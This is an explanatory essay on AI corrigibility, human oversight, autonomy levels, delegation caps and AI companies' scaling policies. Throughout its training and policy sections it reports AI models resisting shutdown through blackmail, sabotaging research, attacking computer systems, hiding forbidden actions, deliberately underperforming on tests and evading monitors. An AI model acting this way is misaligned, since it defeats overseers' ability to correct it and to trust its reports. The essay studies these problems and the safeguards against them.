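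Developers cannot fix this by making a system as uncertain as possible, because a system that is too unsure asks about everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between a machine that resists correction and one too inefficient to be useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the system produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the system had more actions to choose from. That is a bad sign for general-purpose agents, which can take a great many actions. Some uncertainty is still necessary. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the person is imperfectly rational, a system with no uncertainty will not keep its off-switch.

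The game also assumes that the person's decision is the system's only source of further information. If there are others, the system may do better to disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a related result by Garber and colleagues, who found that even an aligned agent may resist shutdown when the two players have different information. The agent may have read an email confirming that the second hotel booking is a duplicate, for example, while the user has looked only at a calendar and would refuse to cancel it. The agent could forward the email, but forwarding evidence doesn't help when it is too long or too technical for the user to absorb in time.

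The most demanding assumption is that the system aims at the person's good. A system with some other fixed aim has no reason to act on what the person's decision reveals about their preferences. The game shows why an agent that is already trying to help should accept correction, but it doesn't show how to build such an agent.

### Obedience and judgement

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what is lost when a system always does as it is told. In the paper's model, a person repeatedly gives a robot orders but sometimes orders the wrong thing. An obedient robot carries out every order. The alternative robot treats orders as evidence of what the person wants, then does whatever best fits its estimate. Milli and colleagues call the extra value this robot produces over the obedient one its "autonomy advantage".

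"Should Robots Be Obedient?" compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses orders to infer what the person wants and acts on that. It proves that the best possible robot of the second kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, and that the two behave identically only if the person always gives the best order. As the second robot learns, it comes to follow orders only when they are right. Its long-run advantage is larger when the person makes more mistakes, but it also takes longer to appear, because bad orders are poor evidence of what the person wants.

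The case for letting machines overrule people depends on the robot having a correct model of what people can care about. Milli and colleagues tested robots with wrong models and found that those whose models included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than they should have, but still did better than a purely obedient robot. When the model left out something the person cared about, robots obeyed too little, because they treated orders that protected the missing value as mistakes, and they could do worse than if they had followed every order.

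"Should Robots Be Obedient?" suggests a partial safeguard. A robot that estimates a person's preferences by picking whichever ones make the person's orders most likely should follow nearly every first order. If it finds itself rejecting first orders, its model is probably missing something, and it should go back to obeying. Overall, the paper recommends aiming for robots that eventually use judgement, but erring on the side of obedience in the meantime.

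The meaning of obedience is unclear because people's orders leave a lot unsaid. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, illustrates four kinds of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it has concluded that a workout would be good for them.

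With each step, the car relies less on the passenger's words and more on its model of the passenger. The rest stop is a good guess if the passenger needs a toilet, but a terrible one if they have just seen a child run into the road. The off-switch game also simplifies the problem by always valuing switching off at zero. Stopping dead on a highway may be the most dangerous option available, so responding well to "stop" sometimes requires the same judgement that makes a system harder to correct.

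Yampolskiy concludes that people can either keep control or hand it to a benevolent machine, but that neither option gives them both control and safety. This is plausible as a claim about perfect safety, since people in charge can give foolish or malicious orders, but it is too stark for ordinary purposes. A more useful test is whether people can overrule a machine's interpretation of their orders, and how soon. A car that is told to stop and pulls over to the shoulder has interpreted the order, but the passenger remains in control if a second order, "No, right here", still works.

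### Designing for correction

Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it accepts being stopped or corrected. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the problem in 2015 with four requirements, which Thorstad lists. A corrigible agent should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tend to repair safety measures such as a broken shutdown button, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it develops. It is difficult to design an agent that meets these requirements and still does its job.

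A natural first attempt is to reward the agent for being shut down. Suppose it expects 10 units of reward for finishing its task and nothing if someone presses a shutdown button first. It then gains by blocking the button. If the designers offer 12 units for being shut down, it gains by getting the button pressed, perhaps by frightening its supervisors. It has no reason to interfere only if the two rewards match exactly. Soares and colleagues found a general way to adjust an agent's goals to achieve this balance, but an agent that is indifferent to the button also has no reason to repair it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes building an agent that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem.

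The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that the problem extends beyond this scheme. His theorem covers agents that satisfy six conditions, most of them standard assumptions about rational choice, in situations where they can affect whether somebody presses the button. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will try to prevent the button from being pressed. If it prefers what it expects to happen after shutdown, it will try to get the button pressed. Such an agent will do neither only if it has no preference between the two outcomes.

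Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences, which differ from indifference. Someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none after the law firm adds £100 to its offer. If they had been indifferent, the extra £100 would have made them prefer law. Thornley's agent has preferences only between outcomes that last equally long. It prefers earning 11 in an hour to earning 10 in an hour, so it works well, but it has no preference between any one-hour outcome and any two-hour outcome. Blocking the shutdown button would only replace shorter runs with longer ones, so the agent has no reason to spend resources on it. Unlike the off-switch game, this proposal does not require the agent to be uncertain about its goals.

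A standard worry about incomplete preferences is that they let an agent trade itself into a loss. An agent with a payoff of 11 in a one-hour run might swap it for 10 in a two-hour run, since it has no preference between the two. It might then swap that for 10 in a one-hour run, which is worse than what it started with. The agent can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it gave up earlier, but designers then have to build in that rule as well.

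Thorstad raises two other objections. The first is to Thornley's condition that the agent cares only about results and not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. Other things being equal, the dog would rather eat the thing, but it would rather drop it if its owner has asked. An agent with conditional preferences of this kind could want to keep running and still stop on request, in which case the theorem's dilemma would not arise. The second objection is that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" by making models perform worse. This might happen with Thornley's agent because, if it has no preference between running for a long time and a short time, it may lack the ordinary reason to guard against accidental stops such as a flat battery.

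*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gets a formal guarantee in a different way, using a version of the off-switch game in which the person and the agent have different information. It replaces a single goal with a small set of goals in strict order of priority, so that no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. The goals include deference, truthfulness and a preference for reversible actions. In the proof, an off-switch counts as working only if the agent shuts down when it waits for the person and is then told to stop, which rules out an agent that waits for permission but has already disabled the switch.

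A strict ordering avoids the calculation that undermined deference in the hotel example, because no amount of confidence in the task can outweigh the duty to wait. The drawback, which Milli and colleagues identified, is that the agent also waits when waiting is a mistake. Like that of Thornley's proposal, the guarantee applies only to an agent that actually has the specified preferences, and developers of language models have to train preferences in because they can't write them in directly.

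### How far training gets

The AI researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful about training. *The Veto Variable* summarises his view that corrigibility may become a stable disposition, which training reinforces, if developers reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown. The best public evidence on whether such dispositions carry over to new situations comes from Anthropic, whose older Claude models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid shutdown.

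In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced most of the problem to a gap in training. Nearly all the safety examples for Claude 4 were ordinary conversations, without the tools that agents use. In unfamiliar situations, the model apparently relied on what it had learned from the internet and fiction about how AIs behave. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

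Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Misbehaviour fell to about 3% when the examples also gave good reasons for the AI's behaviour, and to about 1% with a larger set of such examples. To produce these examples, Kutasov and colleagues instructed the model that wrote them to think about its values, then removed the instruction before training on the answers.

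A set of quite different examples matched the best result with a twenty-eighth as much text. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI, which had no tools and was not itself under threat, gave advice. The model trained on them also did better on a broader safety assessment. The quality of the reasoning again seems to have mattered most. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its "constitution", a document that sets out the values Anthropic intends it to have, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

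Training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs also lowered the rate of blackmail, from 65% to 19%, although none of this material dealt with the test scenarios. Further training did not undo the improvement. These experiments are good evidence that alignment training can improve behavior in situations its examples don't cover. They also show that a good test score can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

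In one transcript that Kutasov and colleagues publish, a retrained model considers blackmailing the engineer who is about to shut it down, but decides to comply with the shutdown. It reasons that the company's leaders have approved the decision through a legitimate process and are entitled to change their priorities. This is the right outcome, but it depends on the model's own judgement that the process is legitimate. In Yampolskiy's terms, this is closer to aligned control than to explicit control. A model that misread the situation, or believed fabricated evidence of a coup at the company, might decide not to comply.

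Kutasov and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem. Their tests cover a limited set of scenarios, and most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models. They also say that Anthropic's auditing cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action. Anthropic also warns in *Claude's Constitution* that the model's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals.

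Experience since then has been less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which showed that some methods generalise much better than others, but it suggests that the better methods have not made good behaviour dependable. He reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

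Checking what training has achieved is also becoming harder. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before acting. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Anthropic is therefore putting more effort into methods for inspecting a model's internal activity directly.

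## How to decide in advance how much a system may do alone

Even if training cannot guarantee that an agent will accept correction, people can limit what it may do before anyone can correct it. Two lines of research on such limits go back to 1978. Engineers graded how much of a job a machine does alone, and economists asked how much freedom to give an expert whose aims differ slightly from one's own.

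An example makes their answers easier to compare. A company uses an AI agent to collect suppliers' invoices from an inbox, check them against its orders and pay them. The agent pays invoices of up to £500 without asking and reports them afterwards, but a clerk has to approve anything larger.

### Scales of autonomy

The oldest of these scales comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. The scale has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it only advises, listing all the options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At level 7 it acts and always reports what it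 did. At level 8 it reports only if asked, at level 9 only if it determines that it should, and at level 10 it acts without involving the person at all.

The invoice agent is at level 5 for large payments and level 7 for small ones. The step from level 6 to level 7 matters most for control, because up to level 6 the clerk can prevent a mistaken payment, and from level 7 on she can only find out about it afterward.

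A single number also doesn't show which parts of the job the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore grades four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For large payments, the invoice agent gathers the documents, compares them and, once the clerk agrees, sends the money. The clerk makes the decision, but she relies on what the agent has gathered. If it overlooked a credit note from the supplier, she may approve the wrong amount, so she has less control than her place on the scale suggests. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to look first at how automation affects the people who work with it, including their workload, their grasp of the situation, their complacency and their skills.

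*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role the user plays. At level 1 the clerk is an operator, who works through the invoices herself and uses the agent to look things up. At level 2 she is a collaborator. She and the agent split the invoices, and she can take over the agent's share. At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent does the work but asks her, for example, which suppliers to pay first. At level 4, which is the invoice agent's level, she is an approver, and the agent contacts her only when it is stuck or needs her to sign off on something important. At level 5 she is an observer, with a log to read and an emergency off-switch.

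Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as separate from ability. They propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given setting. A new tool or setting would invalidate the certificate. To find the level, evaluators would first run the agent without help from a user, then add help round by round until it succeeded. An agent that waits for approval would get stuck in the first round however able it was, so the result does reflect how its developers designed it. But an incompetent agent would get stuck too, so a low level could result from either caution or lack of ability.

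The user on this scale can also be another AI system. An agent at level 4 may have an AI as its approver, with no person involved in its decisions. A rule meant to preserve human control therefore has to require a human approver.

Organisations have started to use these levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts them and requires stricter governance at the higher ones. Level numbers are not comparable between scales, so a contract that allows "level 3 autonomy" is unclear unless it names the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, includes one on which level 2 is "AI as a consultant", where the AI contributes when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the human is the consultant at level 3.

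### Capability and permission

None of these scales gives a company a way to choose a level. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for doing so at the oil company ExxonMobil. It uses one scale for what a system can do (C1 to C5) and another for its "allowed autonomy", or granted autonomy (A1 to A5).

| Allowed level | What people do | What the agent may do |
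|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Carry out the work | Single tasks, when called |
| A2, "instructions on" | Make and carry out every decision | Analyse and recommend |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervise | Actions that have approval, are reversible or come with a safeguard that limits the damage |
| A4, "mind on" | Set goals and constraints beforehand | Whole workflows, including irreversible steps |
| A5, "mind off" | Set policies | Run an operation |

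Reviewers first grade the system's capability, which limits how much autonomy it can be given. A C4 system, one that can plan and complete open-ended work from a goal, can receive at most A4. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, the reviewers lower the level until the risk is acceptable. A system that is too risky even at A1 has to be redesigned or dropped.

The invoice agent's large payments fit A3 because a clerk approves them. Its small payments fit A3 only if the company can reverse them or contain the damage, for instance by holding them overnight. Without either safeguard, the agent is operating at A4. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it is at level 4 either way, because the clerk's role is the same.

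ExxonMobil has applied the procedure to two working systems. One finds gaps in data from drilling sensors and starts jobs to fill them. The reviewers graded its capability C4 but limited its permission to A3, because an unsupervised job could corrupt other systems that use the data. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It has capability C3 but may only advise (A2), because engineers have no independent record to check its conclusions against and cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

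These cases show that a company can use the procedure, but not that it picks the right levels, since Zheng and colleagues give no error rates or comparison with other settings. The procedure leaves the decisive question, whether the risk is acceptable, to a questionnaire the company already had. The first case also shows that reversibility is hard to judge. Zheng and colleagues describe the data repairs as reversible, but justify supervising them on the grounds that a bad one could spread to other systems, and undoing the repair would not necessarily undo its effects there.

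### Autonomy over goals and over means

Two agents at the same level can still differ in what they decide. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "goal autonomy", which stays with the human user, from "solution autonomy", which the user gives to the agent. For example, a company may want to pay its suppliers correctly and on time, and leave the agent to decide how. The agent can then revise its plan, recruit other AI agents and deal directly with outside systems.

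This division of labour is less safe than it sounds, because a choice of means can be as important as a choice of goals. If the current account is nearly empty when a bill is due, the agent might pay late, move money out of the tax reserve or draw on an overdraft. The agent treats these as three ways of reaching one goal, but the finance director sees borrowing as a decision about the company's goals. Reed and colleagues list similar dangers, such as an agent that relies on an untrustworthy assistant or puts its user's aims ahead of customers' interests. To keep control of goals, people therefore have to write down limits on means as well, because an agent cannot be relied on to notice when a step is somebody else's decision.

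Zheng and colleagues compare AI agents to employees, who also have discretion over how they do their work. Reed and colleagues think this comparison fails as a guide to supervision, because agents are less predictable than employees, may tolerate quite different risks than their users do, and give explanations that may not match how they reached a decision. They conclude that supervising agents after they act becomes ineffective for managing risk. That is probably too strong for a payment the bank can recall, but it means that limits on irreversible actions have to be in place before the agent acts.

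### The case against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers would rule out the highest level. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's output. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between branches of the program, chooses which tools to use, and decides in a loop what to do next and when to stop. The highest level is a fully autonomous agent, which the paper defines as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints.

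Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, collected claims about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and examined how 14 values fare as autonomy rises. They found that more autonomy increases both benefits and risks for some values, such as efficiency, but mainly brings more risk for safety, security and privacy. They draw the line at agents that write their own code, which can open security holes that nobody foresaw. If developers instead decide what code an agent can use, they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. Agents that write their own code can also produce arbitrary programs, which no general method can certify.

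Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only when they compared different warning systems. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit from full autonomy that could justify such risks, and they favour semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control.

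Feng and colleagues suggest two situations in which full autonomy might be justified. The first is work so complex that users cannot follow it and introduce more errors than they remove. Here they do disagree with Mitchell and colleagues, but it is hard to establish that a given case qualifies, because someone has to judge the agent's results to show that users make them worse. The second is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions have no effect on the outside world. Here the two groups disagree less than they seem to, because a closed environment is itself a constraint, and an agent that cannot get out of it doesn't meet Mitchell and colleagues' full definition.

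The definition causes another difficulty. Suppose the invoice agent writes a ten-line script to read a badly formatted bill. It then does what the highest level describes, even if a clerk approves every payment. Whether it counts as fully autonomous depends on whether anything confines the script. *Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but coding agents write and run new programs every day. A ban on running self-written code would therefore prohibit many useful tools, yet still allow an agent that cannot run its own code but could do great harm because it controls a large bank balance.

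Mitchell and colleagues' survey identifies which risks grow with autonomy but does not measure them, so it can't show that the risks begin to outweigh the benefits at that particular level. In their nuclear example, people caught the error because they had a second source of information and enough time to consult it, and nuclear retaliation cannot be undone. The example supports a narrower rule that machines should not make the final decision when all of these conditions hold. It is much less clear that this rule should apply to tasks such as filing invoices.

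### What freedom to give a biased expert

Both sides of this dispute treat autonomy as a ladder, while economists treat it as a set of permitted actions. They study a principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent, who knows more but wants something slightly different. The principal cannot pay the agent to behave and can only decide beforehand which actions to permit. The agent then picks the permitted action it likes best. Legislatures face this problem with officials who know how much spending is needed but tend to overspend. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) traces the theory from Bengt Holmström's work in 1978 through papers by Melumad and Shibano (1991) and Alonso and Matouschek (2008).

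Suppose the invoice agent has to settle bills for repair work whose fair price is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000. The agent has worked out the fair price from the job records, but the company doesn't know it. Call the fair price, in thousands of pounds, the state θ, which lies between 0 and 1. If the agent pays a, the company's loss is (a − θ)², so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The agent has a bias, b, perhaps because its training rewarded it for satisfying suppliers, and it aims to pay θ + b. With a bias of 0.2, it aims to overpay by £200.

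An agent with full freedom overpays by b every time, so the loss is b². If the agent has no freedom, the company sets one price for all jobs. The best such price is 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. Full freedom is therefore better than none as long as b² is less than 1/12, or b is below about 0.29, so a fairly biased agent who knows the facts of each job can still be more useful than a fixed price that ignores them.

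The company can do better than either by setting a cap, a highest permitted payment, and leaving the agent free below it. Under a cap c, the agent pays θ + b until it reaches c, so the cap takes effect whenever the fair price is above c − b. In those cases the agent always pays c, and the best single payment is the average fair price, which is halfway between c − b and 1. Setting c equal to that average gives

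c = 1 − b.

For a bias of 0.2, the cap is 0.8 and takes effect when the fair price is above 0.6. Between 0.6 and 0.8 it reduces the overpayment. Above 0.8 it makes the agent underpay, by £200 at worst. Below 0.6 it does nothing, and the agent goes on overpaying by £200. The average loss is

(1 − 2b) × b² + ⅔b³ = b² − (4/3)b³,

where the first term covers the cases in which the agent is free and the second those in which the cap takes effect.

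| Bias b | Loss with full freedom | Loss with no freedom | Best cap | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.3, giving the agent full freedom is worse than fixing the price, but letting it choose any price up to a cap is still much better than fixing the price. So a system that can't be trusted to act freely may still deserve some discretion. Once the bias reaches 0.5, the cap no longer helps, because the agent would always pay at least 0.5, and the company does best to fix the price at 0.5.

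Even when an agent's bias is known, allowing only a few suitable actions can be better than setting a cap. In an example from Jia, restated here in terms of payments, the fair price is equally likely to be £400 or £900, and the agent wants to pay £100 too much. The best cap is £900, which makes the agent pay the fair price for expensive jobs but lets it pay £500 for cheap ones. If the company permits only payments of £400 and £900, the agent always pays the fair price, because £400 is closer than £900 to the £500 it would like to pay for a cheap job.

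The company has to know which prices are likely before it can write such a menu. Jia proves that if a principal knows only the average state, and the bias is smaller than that average, it gets the best worst-case guarantee by drawing the cap at random from a suitable range and then announcing it. No fixed cap does as well. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) lets the bias vary with the state and finds that a random cap is best only if the disagreement at the lowest state is small enough. Jia admits that lotteries over legal limits are uncommon, so the results are more useful as a warning that the formula 1 − b depends on assumptions about which cases will come up.

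### Where the theory fails for AI

The company in the example knows how biased its agent is. Developers of AI models do not. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, extend the theory to an unknown bias. If the biases are not too large, the best rule is a single cap at

1 − √(mean² + variance),

where the mean and variance describe the principal's beliefs about the bias. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be perfectly faithful (b = 0) or heavily biased (b = 0.4). The mean is 0.2, as before, but the variance of 0.04 brings the cap down from 0.80 to 0.72, and the average loss rises from 0.029 to 0.044. Asking the agent how biased it is doesn't help, because it will give whichever answer brings it the most freedom.

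Bergemann and colleagues show that setting an agent's cap by its test results, as AI companies do when they tie a model's release to its scores, works only in some circumstances. An able agent can hide its ability by doing badly on purpose, but a weak one can't fake ability it lacks. If abler agents are less biased, the company can give them looser caps, so they gain by showing what they can do. If abler agents are more biased, the company would like to give them tighter caps, so they gain by pretending to be weak, and testing is no better than one common cap for everyone. Bergemann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which leading models deliberately underperformed when told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

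Even this version needs a good estimate of the mean and variance, and the bias must not change. An agent's aims can change with a new version of the model or with different instructions, so a limit based on last month's agent may not suit this month's. The bias may also have no fixed direction. A cap that limits overpayment won't stop an agent from underpaying suppliers to make the company's accounts look good.

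A more basic problem is that the theory describes an action by one number. The invoice agent also writes emails, opens attachments and edits supplier records, and a cap on payments does not stop it from emailing the company's bank details to a stranger. People cannot list every action open to an agent with a browser, let alone rank them from too little to too much. Even when one number is enough to describe the action, an agent limited to £500 per payment could still pay £2,000 if it can make four payments, so the limit also has to cover totals over a period.

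The principal must also be able to enforce the cap. In the theory, the agent cannot take a forbidden action, but a real agent may find a way to. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent might devise a process that overrides a safeguard. Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 report in The Times that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself. It is therefore safer to have the bank refuse payments above £500 without a second signature than to state the limit only in the agent's instructions. The company must also keep to the cap itself and not loosen it after a run of good results, as people often do.

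### Setting limits action by action

The theory's focus on permitted actions is still useful even when a company cannot estimate its agent's bias, because the company can usually find out what would happen if a particular action went wrong. Four criteria help with this: whether people can reverse the action, how much harm it could do, how fast the agent can repeat it, and how easily someone can check it.

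Reversibility comes first because it makes harm recoverable. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that saves changes to a code repository, where programmers can restore the earlier version, with one that sends commands to a chemical plant. A payment is somewhere in between. The company can stop it while it sits in a queue, may be able to recall it the next day, and has probably lost it after a month. Delaying actions before they take effect is a simple way to make more of them reversible, if somebody checks the queue.

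The possible harm depends on how fast the system acts as well as on the size of each action. If the invoice agent makes 200 payments a day and the clerk reviews them once a week, up to 1,000 payments of £500 can go out before she sees any of them. That puts £500,000 at risk, although no single payment is above the limit. Daily reviews would reduce the amount to £100,000, and so would keeping the weekly review but limiting each day's total to £20,000. The daily limit is more dependable because it works even when the clerk is ill.

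How easily people can check a system's work depends partly on the evidence available. The clerk can compare a payment with an order and a delivery note, neither of which the agent wrote. ExxonMobil's two systems differed in this important respect. People could check the data repairs against an independent record, but they could check the engineering advice only against an engineer's judgement.

For the invoice agent, these criteria might lead to the following limits.

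| Action | Can the company reverse it? | Worst likely harm | How can the clerk check it? | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a payment | Yes | Wasted time | Against the order | None |
| Pay a known supplier up to £500 | Yes, while the bank holds it overnight | The day's total | Against the order and delivery note | Report afterwards, with a daily maximum |
| Pay a larger invoice | Seldom | The full amount | Against the order and delivery note | Clerk approves |
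| Email a supplier | No | Disclosure of confidential information | By reading it first | Standard messages only |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Not once money has gone out | Every later payment goes to a thief | By phoning the supplier | Clerk makes the change |

The agent has a different level of autonomy in almost every row, so a single grade for the whole agent is a poor basis for a decision. The most dangerous action, changing a bank account number, is also technically the easiest. Any script can do it, so a limit based on the agent's ability would not have restricted it.

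The criteria can conflict. Some actions are irreversible but have to happen faster than a person can respond, such as shutting a valve when the pressure in a pipeline jumps. Waiting for approval would take too long, and reviewing the action later would not undo it. People then have to decide beforehand, by restricting the agent to a few actions whose effects they have studied and choosing a default for when it is unsure. If they can't describe those actions well enough to restrict the agent to them, they are not ready to delegate the job.

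## Limits already written into laws and company policies

A company that uses an AI agent to pay invoices can have its bank block forbidden payments, but developers of the most capable AI models have mostly had to restrain themselves. Since 2023 they have published rules for what they will do if a model becomes dangerous, and governments have begun to add their own. Each rule needs someone to set a limit, someone to measure whether a system has reached it, and someone who must then act. A rule's value depends on whether anyone can measure the limit it sets, whether the person measuring is independent, and whether people have followed the rule when doing so was expensive.

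### Thresholds and promised responses

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, which is a certain level of ability, such as enough biological skill to help someone make a weapon. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example.

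The most important thresholds for human control are those for AI that does AI research, because a model that speeds up research could produce other dangerous abilities faster than people can test for them. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the policy it replaced, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Threshold | What the model can do | Promised response |
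|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "AI R&D-4" (until February 2026) | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | Make a written case that the company has dealt with the main risks of misalignment |
| Anthropic, "automated R&D" (July 2026 wording) | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Log and monitor AI development, assess alignment, publish risk reports with outside review |
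| OpenAI, "High" self-improvement | Help as much as a mid-career research engineer assigned to every researcher would have in 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, "Critical" self-improvement | Do research at a superhuman level, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |

These limits are hard to measure. If AI normally becomes nine times more powerful in a year, counting both computing power and better algorithms, the doubled pace in Anthropic's threshold means growth of 81 times, or two years' progress in one. Someone has to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help, then judge whether automation plausibly caused the difference. In July, Anthropic added that the pace test is not met if AI systems doing research merely make up for a slowdown elsewhere, even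 if progress is dramatically faster than it would have been without them. AI could therefore do a large share of the research without meeting the test. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI's Critical threshold has a different problem, which is that its speed test applies only after the faster pace has lasted several months. In OpenAI's example, a new generation of models might then take four weeks, so a company that waited three months to be sure would have about three new generations before it had to stop. The other test, a superhuman research agent, is meant to give earlier warning. But *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI doesn't explain how such an agent differs from models that are already superhuman at narrow tasks.

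Both companies have also loosened the thresholds that dealt most directly with autonomy. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint", which triggers more testing but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. It had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind didn't justify the stricter standard. In April 2025, OpenAI split up its "model autonomy" category. Self-improvement kept its thresholds, but self-replication and acting for long periods without human direction became "research categories", which have no thresholds, because OpenAI did not yet understand these risks well enough. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) describes the new categories as an addition to OpenAI's monitoring, which is also true, since they also cover concealing abilities and evading safeguards.

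People inside each company make the decisions. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff reviews the test results and recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models create the risk anyway.

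According to *OpenAI's red line*, outside groups evaluated GPT-5.5 in every tracked category except self-improvement, and a British and an American government institute both tested its cyber abilities. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticizes OpenAI for not stating how sure it must be that a safeguard works, and concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment.

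### The promise to pause

Under its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause training and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund point out that this promise always had an exception. At first, the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy on, Anthropic could also relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

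On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive says it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons in its announcement. The first was that the thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. The second was that one company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. The research organisation RAND judged that security that could stop the most capable states from stealing a model was not currently possible.

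Anthropic replaced its AI R&D-4 threshold at an awkward time, just as its models were getting close to it. On 10 February, the company had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a far higher one. Anthropic had not simply ignored the problem, since it had already begun writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models.

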